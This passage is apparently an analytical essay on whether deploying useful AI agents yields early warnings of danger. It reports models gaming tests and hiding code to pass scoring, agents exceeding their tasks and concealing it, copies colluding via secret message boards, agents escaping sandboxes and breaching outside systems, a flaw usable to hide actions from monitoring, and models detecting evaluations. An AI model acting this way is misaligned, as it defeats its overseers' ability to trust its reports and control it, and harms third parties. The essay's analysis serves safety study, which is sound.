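His hope about reward hacking fared worse. By mid-2025, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had found models from several developers cheating on its tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. They were useful but still far from replacing human professionals.

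METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR ran the model in a very simple loop, in which it takes an action, sees the result and repeats, and these separate steps did not stop it from cheating.

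The cheating also made the model's ability hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. METR also says that the instructions given to an agent can affect how often it cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

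METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, because this suggests that they would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR credits OpenAI with closely monitoring its internal use of the model and with not punishing the model for what it writes in its reasoning, since punishment could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR might become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, but METR states that their review did not change its conclusions.

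OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Splitting work between several copies therefore gives a system new ways to hide what it does. However, the copies communicate in messages that a supervisor can read, so this concealment is easier to discover than concealment inside a single model.

METR (2025) provides more direct evidence that written reasoning helps supervisors. It studied whether models reveal when they have used a clue to reach an answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue's use. This favours Christiano's view for tasks difficult enough to require written reasoning, though it is less help with harmful acts simple enough to need none.

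Requiring readable steps may also reduce performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes that the evaluators could see, many of them in a dense shorthand it had invented. The score rose to 99.9% when the software also preserved private reasoning that the evaluators could not see and summarised long histories. OpenAI may be able to read that reasoning, but outside supervisors would have to accept lower performance to see what the model carries forward.

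None of these tests settles whether readable agents are safer at the same level of ability. A fair test would take two systems that are equally good at a task, one a weaker model in elaborate agent software and the other a stronger model in a simple loop, and count how often each cheats. Until somebody runs that test, the case for readable agents rests mainly on the chance to catch misbehaviour. Christiano had a stronger hope, that such agents would have little reason to misbehave, but this looks mistaken for the agents companies actually built.

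### How much overhang remained in 2026

The overhang argument holds only if existing models can do much more than people currently get from them. On programming tasks that an agent completes alone, better software around the model appears to add little. In February, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It found no statistically significant difference between these time horizons and those of the same models in METR's own general-purpose software. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's software in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

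*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the opposite claim. It attributes much of the recent gain in real-world capability to Claude Code and Codex rather than to better models, and says METR's software is almost certainly worse than these products. METR's comparison contradicts the claim about its software for the two models it tested, but the main claim could still be true. Programmers using these products usually check the work and redirect the agent, whereas METR's tasks involve no human help. A product could therefore greatly increase what a person gets done without making the agent any better at working alone.

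Dividing work between several copies of a model helps somewhat. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of a task to subagents. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 88.0, so the 3.1-point gain from using subagents was about four times the gain from the new model alone. But scores this close to 100 leave no room for a very large jump on this test.

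On more varied tasks, the choice of software can matter much more. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on questions that required web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked in three kinds of agent software: a simple loop, a version that planned before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the software, excluding runs affected by a technical fault, and by 14 points with those runs included.

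The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their software. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from planning on the harder questions, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only about 6 points. This is one independent researcher's study, and the simple loop had different web tools from the other two. Starace also left the models' built-in reasoning off. Software that makes a model plan first may partly replace that reasoning, so the differences could be smaller in ordinary use.

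Some apparent overhangs exist only in tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% with two settings changed. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised the history, and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

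This tripling came from settings that OpenAI already used in ChatGPT and Codex, so its customers had much of the benefit before the test showed it. Outsiders who relied on the official score would still have underestimated the model, and its real abilities could have surprised them. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games show how large such an error can be. With visible notes alone, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on reasoning effort. With OpenAI's own memory management, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort.

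Other developers do find improvements that a model's maker has not yet put into use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) identifies "refinement loops," in which a program repeatedly revises a proposed solution in response to feedback, as the defining theme of 2025 work on the prize's puzzles. Some teams built these loops on top of commercial models, so they could improve results without training a new frontier model. This is the kind of progress the overhang argument is about.

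A larger reserve of unused capability may lie in what people allow agents to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more independence than users give them. In Claude Code, the typical stretch of work between one human instruction and the next lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models alone probably do not explain it. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, as many new users joined.

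Anthropic contrasts this with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human nearly five hours. The comparison is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent runs, and an agent might finish a five-hour human task in 40 minutes. A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work, so users may be right to withhold some of the autonomy they do.

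The unused capability is probably greatest outside programming. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample of business traffic, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code. Hospitals, courts and schools have had less investment in agents, and fewer of their tasks can be checked this way. If they all adopted agents within a year or two, the change could feel sudden even without a new model.

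These differences change Christiano's estimate. He argues that speeding up neglected fields returns the most time. Coding agents, with revenue on Cursor's scale, are no longer neglected, so a company that speeds them up today can expect to get back less than his half-day, particularly if it develops training methods that also improve later models. Software that compensates for one model's weaknesses has little direct effect on when dangerous models arrive if the next model no longer needs it. Nearly the whole day then comes back, though its sales offset some of this by adding to frontier funding. Applying existing models in a neglected field such as medicine should also return more time than further work on coding agents, because it uses up gains that would otherwise come later and adds little to the methods for training stronger models.

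## What wide use reveals about dangerous behaviour

Christiano's trade is worthwhile only if people learn something from useful agents before dangerous models arrive. For this early warning to work, a model has to handle enough tasks for a dangerous failure to occur, and people have to notice the failure and establish that the model caused it. A developer or government can decide whether to act only after that.

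### How a failure becomes a warning

Wide use helps most with the first step, because it produces failures that are too rare for a laboratory to see. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A laboratory that gives it 10,000 test tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing this happen even once:

*1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095*

Customers who give the same agent a million tasks a day will trigger the failure about ten times a day.

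Users won't notice all ten. A programmer soon finds out that an agent has deleted the wrong files, but may never learn that it also read a password it didn't need. Users who do notice may say nothing, or complain only to the company. In July 2025 a user reported on the social network X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database. The report attracted so much attention that Replit had to change the agent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) mentions the case as one that first came to light on X.

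Tracing a failure to a model can be harder than noticing the failure. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI could trace the breach because it had records of what its own agents had done. If the attacker had been running a model that anyone can download, Hugging Face might never have found out which one.

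Identifying the model that acted does not explain why it did so. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would try to find out what motives led to the misbehaviour and how training produced them. Without that knowledge, a developer may block only the observed action and leave the underlying tendency in place.

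### The case for gradual release

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing gradually stronger models so that people and governments could see what AI does and adapt to it. This argument assumes that each model is similar enough to the next for the lessons to carry over.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cautious approach to release. A developer begins with tests and small-scale use, and gives more people access only as evidence of safety accumulates. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and designs new tests around any surprising behaviour. It can restrict or withdraw the model at any time.

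Release can expose problems that testing a model in isolation would miss. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that a released model interacts with other software, other models and organisations, and that some failures arise only from these interactions. Malicious users try things that testers did not think of, and some harms take a long time to develop. A model can also become more capable after release, without further training, when outsiders find better ways to use it.

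They illustrate this with an imaginary company that has safely sold a model for a long time and then lets customers send it many more requests per hour. Agent programs that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, and start-ups sell them to the public. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The model has not changed, so repeating the original tests would have revealed nothing new.

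The imaginary company solves the problem by restoring the old limit for most customers, which it can do only because it controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore leave open-weight models out of their proposal. Users of these models can discover a danger just as well, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Releasing AI systems to learn how they behave also exposes people to risks they never agreed to take. Dilip Sarangan, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, asks, "When did society become a testing environment?" and adds that nobody governs aviation or medicine this way. Medical regulators do learn from a drug's wide use, but only after it has been tested on volunteers and approved. Britain's regulator, for example, collects patients' reports of side effects through its Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare with their own work on AI.

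Gradual release also makes sense only while the failures are survivable. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose an extreme risk even if its developer released it to only a few people under tight restrictions.

### Where the warnings of 2025 and 2026 came from

Sorting the main incidents by where they happened gives some idea of how much commercial use contributes.

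| Setting | Incident | When it happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Criminals extort organisations with Claude Code | By August 2025 | Anthropic |
| Commercial use | Spies attack organisations with Claude Code | September 2025 | Anthropic, in November |
| Commercial use | An agent publicly shames a programmer who rejected its code | Early 2026 | The programmer |
| Mostly internal use | Agents exceed their instructions and sometimes hide it | By spring 2026 | Mainly Anthropic |
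| Training runs | Agents secretly exchange messages and reach the internet | May and June 2026 | OpenAI, in August |
| Safety test | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face |
| Safety test | Anthropic's models breach outside organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in July |
| Safety test | Models from two developers hack real people | By August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute |

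The clearest warnings from commercial use concern misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. According to the AI Incident Database, the report also described fraudulent remote employment linked to North Korea and the sale of AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic banned the accounts, added safeguards and shared evidence with the authorities.

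In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation, which it described publicly in November. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations around the world, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A laboratory can measure whether a model can attack a network, but it has much more trouble predicting how and when a real espionage group will organise a campaign around the model.

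Commercial use has also produced many reports of agents misbehaving on their own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for "scheming", defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. An inexpensive language model filtered these down to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9. After the researchers removed duplicates and experiments, 698 incidents scored 5 or more.

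In most of these 698 incidents, little was at stake or the evidence was incomplete. The lowest qualifying score went to 516 of them, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. Its owner later shared the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly call for this. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents, but they found several kinds of behaviour that had previously appeared only in experiments.

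Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a factor of 4.9, while posts about scheming in general rose by a factor of only 1.7. This suggests that growing interest in the subject does not explain the whole increase. But Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in early 2026, which suggests that the use of agents was also growing very fast, so incidents could have multiplied without any model becoming more likely to misbehave. To check whether this happened, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents performed, which they cannot learn from posts on X.

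The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the three researchers work, now runs a Loss of Control Observatory that tracks such posts. It recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since January, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The earlier study counted 319 in the month to March 12, so if the observatory counts the same way, incidents have not risen steadily since then. The Hugging Face attack also made the news in July, which may have led more people to report strange behaviour.

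AI companies also use their strongest models themselves, often before customers can. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, and METR believes most of those happened in real use. Anthropic described 21 of the 24 in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, so many probably happened while its own staff were using the models.

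In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have kept such a deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down.

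The most serious warnings about autonomous behaviour came from training and tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack back to training runs in May. On May 12 an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents later used the same channel to share discoveries, including ways to reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. An internal team saw some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue.

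In early July OpenAI cleared the agents' message board while repairing an affected system, without understanding the board's importance. It then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had built another board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI was running found the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

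The agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI later found that its scoring system did not include the check they had expected, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Other developers had similar incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Meta said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and Google has disclosed a breach.

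The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out a hacking campaign against real people during one of its own cybersecurity tests. The incident involved 122 runs of the test, and AISI called it a "serious incident", according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which draws on The Guardian. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places this and two other incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2 of a five-level scale for loss of control, on which Level 0 is normal.

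### Whether these warnings required commercial use

An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, played a smaller part. OpenAI would therefore have seen most of the same behaviour in training and testing even if no customer had used its products that summer. A company that speeds up adoption can't take much credit for warnings like this one.

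Tests can also reveal more than commercial use because developers make them harder and run them with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The most active agents also used unusually large amounts of computation for reasoning. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If a failure is 100 times rarer in a product, customers need to run 100 times as many tasks to see it as often.

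The sorting exaggerates the role of tests, though, because testers keep complete records and read some of them, while most commercial conversations are private. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and put only the most interesting in its catalogue. Commercial agents may misbehave just as seriously without anyone recording it. Tommy Shaffer Shane told The Guardian that his observatory sees similar behaviour in wider use, although people sometimes think it occurs only in tests.

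Commercial use is much harder to replace as a source of evidence about misuse. Developers can hire people to imitate attackers, but Anthropic learned what actual criminals and spies wanted from Claude by watching them use it. Commercial use also shows how often ordinary users run into a problem, which tests built to provoke failures cannot measure.

Developers usually learn less from each additional user when a model already has many. In the earlier example, a one-in-100,000 failure occurs about ten times in a million daily tasks. Doubling use would produce about 20 cases a day, but a developer would learn little from the second ten. Faster adoption helps mainly by exposing still rarer failures and by bringing models into unfamiliar kinds of work. Developers will therefore probably learn less from ten thousand more programmers using coding agents than from the first few hundred hospitals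 to use agents.

Commercial demand also helped create the behaviour that the tests exposed. OpenAI sells systems in which several agents divide up a task, and it trains models to work this way. It believes the secret messages began when models applied this training in situations where they were supposed to work alone. Without a market for cooperating agents, OpenAI would have had less reason to train them, and there might have been no message board.

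### What harmless use cannot rule out

Some dangers appear only above a certain level of ability. Shevlane and colleagues note that some capabilities emerge only in larger models, and that the riskiest scenarios combine several dangerous capabilities. A model that can deceive a supervisor but cannot plan weeks ahead might do little harm, as might one that can plan but not deceive. Years of experience with these two models would then give little warning of what a model with both abilities could do.

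The cheating in the Hugging Face attack was less of a surprise, because researchers already knew from METR's tests of weaker models that models cheated. But those tests had given them little idea of the scale, and they had not seen hundreds of agents cooperate to break into another company in order to cheat.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of records from tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. A model that acts to avoid being restricted could use this ability to behave well during tests.

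Commercial use can reveal some dangerous behaviour because it shows how a model behaves when it has real work to do. But a model that is hiding its intentions has no reason to reveal them during routine office work. It might wait for an opportunity that ordinary customers almost never provide, such as access to the computers that store its parameters. Even millions of harmless conversations would not show whether a model was trustworthy or waiting for such an opportunity.

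Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were in an evaluation, and many kept going because they were reasoning about how to satisfy the scoring system. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway, while others refused to join. So a model can look more dangerous or safer in tests than it would be in ordinary use.

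Outsiders also see only the incidents that companies notice and disclose. METR says companies may have missed or not reported much more severe ones. The four companies in METR's risk assessment could remove non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR saying so. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions, partly to maintain its working relationships.

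The outside investigation of the Hugging Face case was also limited. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR (2026) took no payment for the work, but its review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the events of May and June.

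Disclosure can come months late. Anthropic's first breaches occurred in April and became public at the end of July. The 2026 incidents also extended to US government websites, including a Medicare portal. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed government sites over the summer. Detection could be faster. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the industry's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

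A long harmless record can make people more confident than they should be. If a model completes 3 million tasks without a dangerous failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million:

*upper limit on failure rate ≈ 3 / number of harmless tasks*

The rule applies only to the same model doing the same kinds of tasks, and only if somebody would have noticed a failure. It also assumes the model does not choose when to fail. The record has to start again from zero with each new model. OpenAI's internal research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it did most of the damage, so a good record with one might have been weak evidence about the other.

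Fixing the failures that people notice can make a model look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues warn that developers who keep selecting models that pass safety tests may end up with training methods that produce deceptive models. Fixing whatever customers complain about could have the same result, since customers complain only about what they notice. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the outside investigation, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". If later models become better at hiding what they do, a year without known incidents could mean either that they behaved safely or that nobody caught them.

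Harmless use should also change few minds if everyone expected it. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, quoted in TheWrap, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, yet he considers the risk from present models low. He worries about a much stronger system that AI itself helps to build. Someone who thinks AI will always be safe also expects present models to do little harm, so another uneventful year would not show which of them is right. Experience can settle such a disagreement only where the two sides expect different things from present models. Christiano's hope about reward hacking was such a prediction, and METR's tests could count against it.

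## Whether warnings lead to restraint

A warning lowers risk only if people believe it, can act on it, and do so in time. In 2023, researchers argued over how likely this was because they had to decide whether to publish what language models could do. The response to the incidents of July 2026 provides some evidence of who was right.

### The value of knowing what AI can do

One drawback of publishing the results of tests on AI systems is that a company that learns models are better than it thought may invest more in them. In his 2023 post, Christiano guessed that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as this drawback, but he called this a wild guess.

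He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. A developer that underestimates its model won't guard it well enough against theft. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly assumes the model can't tell a test from real use. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend.

He also expected publication to speed AI up only slightly. The people most eager to build larger models were already running short of chips, investment and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would add little. They also knew from daily work what models could do, so publication would mostly inform outsiders such as officials. Researchers also tend to find the same ideas independently. Within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, several had separately discovered the benefits of having a model write out its reasoning.

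Suppose that publishing a set of test results adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk by speeding AI up. Christiano's ratio then implies a benefit of 0.5 to 1 points. That benefit depends on how companies and governments respond, and they may do less than he expected. If *s* is the share of the expected benefit that materialises, then:

*change in risk = acceleration cost − s × expected benefit*

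The risk falls if *s* is above 20% for a ratio of 5, or above 10% for a ratio of 10. Publishing would therefore be worthwhile even if people ignored most warnings.

The case for launching a product is weaker because a product also brings in revenue and attracts competitors. If a launch added 0.5 points of risk through acceleration and people learned only as much from it as from the test results, *s* would have to exceed 50% even at the higher ratio. At the lower ratio, the launch could at best leave the risk unchanged.

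### Cotra's survey and Soares's objection

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who later worked on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. She wanted to pay researchers to measure what systems built on language models can do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

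Cotra worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise when many people could each take a risky step alone. The most optimistic of them may take it even if most of the others think it harmful. To check that she wasn't making this mistake, she consulted 47 senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years.

Of the 47 people she asked, 30 replied: 25 considered the plan positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who did not reply had opposed it, the 25 would still have been a narrow majority. But 11 of the 30 described their first reaction as torn, so support was less comfortable than the totals suggest.

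Cotra chose whom to survey, although she tried to include several schools of thought, and the replies were not anonymous. One reader objected that someone independent should have run the survey, because Cotra had great influence over funding in the field and her invitation began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme. People who may need a grant have a reason not to tell a funder that her plan is harmful. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano and that his organisation's testing team therefore could not apply for the money.

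The survey was about measuring what AI can do, so it gives little support to building products faster. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, thought the answer depended on how much of the money would go into improving agents. He thought training runs costing under $1 million were probably good on balance, but a $5 million run that trained models on many different games seemed bad to him.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, was one of the four who had no idea. He saw a good chance that tests would miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also doubted that accurate tests would help much, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities were found.

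Soares expected developers to react to warning signs in one of two ways. They might carry on regardless, or train their models until the signs disappeared. Alternatively, they might realise how much trouble they were in, slow down drastically and look for another kind of technology. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on the current kind of AI straight away. He accepted that tests could help people set and enforce such limits, but did not expect people to use them that way.

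Christiano and Soares thus disagreed about what companies and governments lacked. Better information is very useful if they would act once they understood the danger, but much less so, however accurate it is, if they would have no idea what to do.

### Whether a shock changes policy

A warning shot might lead to restraint even if test results do not. Christiano thought information about capabilities would be an extremely important influence on policy unless something more dramatic happened first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. An incident with a victim reaches people who never read technical reports. It is also harder to dismiss than a company's claim that its product is dangerously powerful, which can sound like advertising.

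One reader of his post argued that understanding the danger might be enough to produce restraint, even without a treaty. If a country's leaders believed that a kind of AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone, they would have reason to ban it at home whatever other countries did. Christiano was generally optimistic about coordination, but he thought states would probably have to do somewhat better than they had in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

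A shock may still lead to little restraint. The company responsible can repair the fault and continue. Its competitors can blame the company's carelessness and change nothing. A government may decide that it must be the first to have such a powerful technology. And survivable warnings usually cause little damage, so everyone can put off expensive decisions.

Preparation may matter as much as the size of the shock. A company with written conditions for stopping can apply them the same day instead of arguing over what to do while the danger continues. Soares had made roughly this complaint, and events in the second half of 2026 tested it.

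### The response after July 2026

| Date | Step | Did the summer's incidents prompt it? | Can outsiders enforce it? | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Largely | No | Short delay |
| August | Debate over the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | They made it more urgent | No | None directly |
| September 12 | The four biggest labs endorse a slower pace | Probably in part | No | None directly |
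| September 20 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A new incident did | No | 11 days |
| September 28 | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of that model did | No | Unknown |
| September 29 | Companies sign the White House accord | Probably in part | No | None required |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a training delay | No, by its own account | No | At least six weeks for one company |

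OpenAI reacted much faster the second time. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until August 28. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company cited security and alignment concerns. The announcement came four weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and 14 weeks after the first agent left a note for the others.

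In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models within about a day. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on October 1. The July attack probably explains much of this difference, since by September the company was looking for this kind of behaviour.

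The September pause also led to repairs. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they found and tightened its network. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. A warning can therefore reduce risk without slowing AI for long, because other people's software becomes safer too.

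It is less certain how much safer OpenAI itself became. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found earlier in the year in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

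Anthropic also held back some of its work in August. After disclosing its own breaches, it halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced on August 31.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters carried on September 28. Tests like these can prevent harm to customers, but a company that shelves a model can still use it internally or train a successor. The decision may therefore have held back the product without slowing frontier AI development.

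Public statements in September suggest that the leading companies came to believe the warnings, or at least found it wise to appear to. Amodei published an essay on September 12 arguing that the industry should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant somewhat less growth.

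Companies did not turn this into a joint commitment to slow down. Two days later, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. At the end of November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. It also said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

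### Which steps the incidents caused

Several of the ideas that gained support after July were older than the incidents. In June, Amodei used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to call for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, as The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body to test frontier models in an *Economist* article dated July 14, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

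The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed a similar course. Its supporters wanted the field to prepare so that it could slow down if necessary. Commentators were already debating the letter when the news about OpenAI's agents and their message board entered the discussion. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the news left many people far more alarmed. The incidents made people more receptive to the letter, but its signers did not commit to a date or length for a pause. On August 19, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

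Anthropic's training delay is the longest of the announced pauses and the hardest to attribute to a warning. The company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei stated that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the main purpose was to improve alignment and better protect the model's weights, or parameters.

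Anthropic had its own breaches to learn from, so the summer's events may still have influenced the standard it set. But its October prospectus had already attributed a delay of "more than a month" to the risk that outsiders might steal the model's weights, which is a different danger from agents breaking out of a test.

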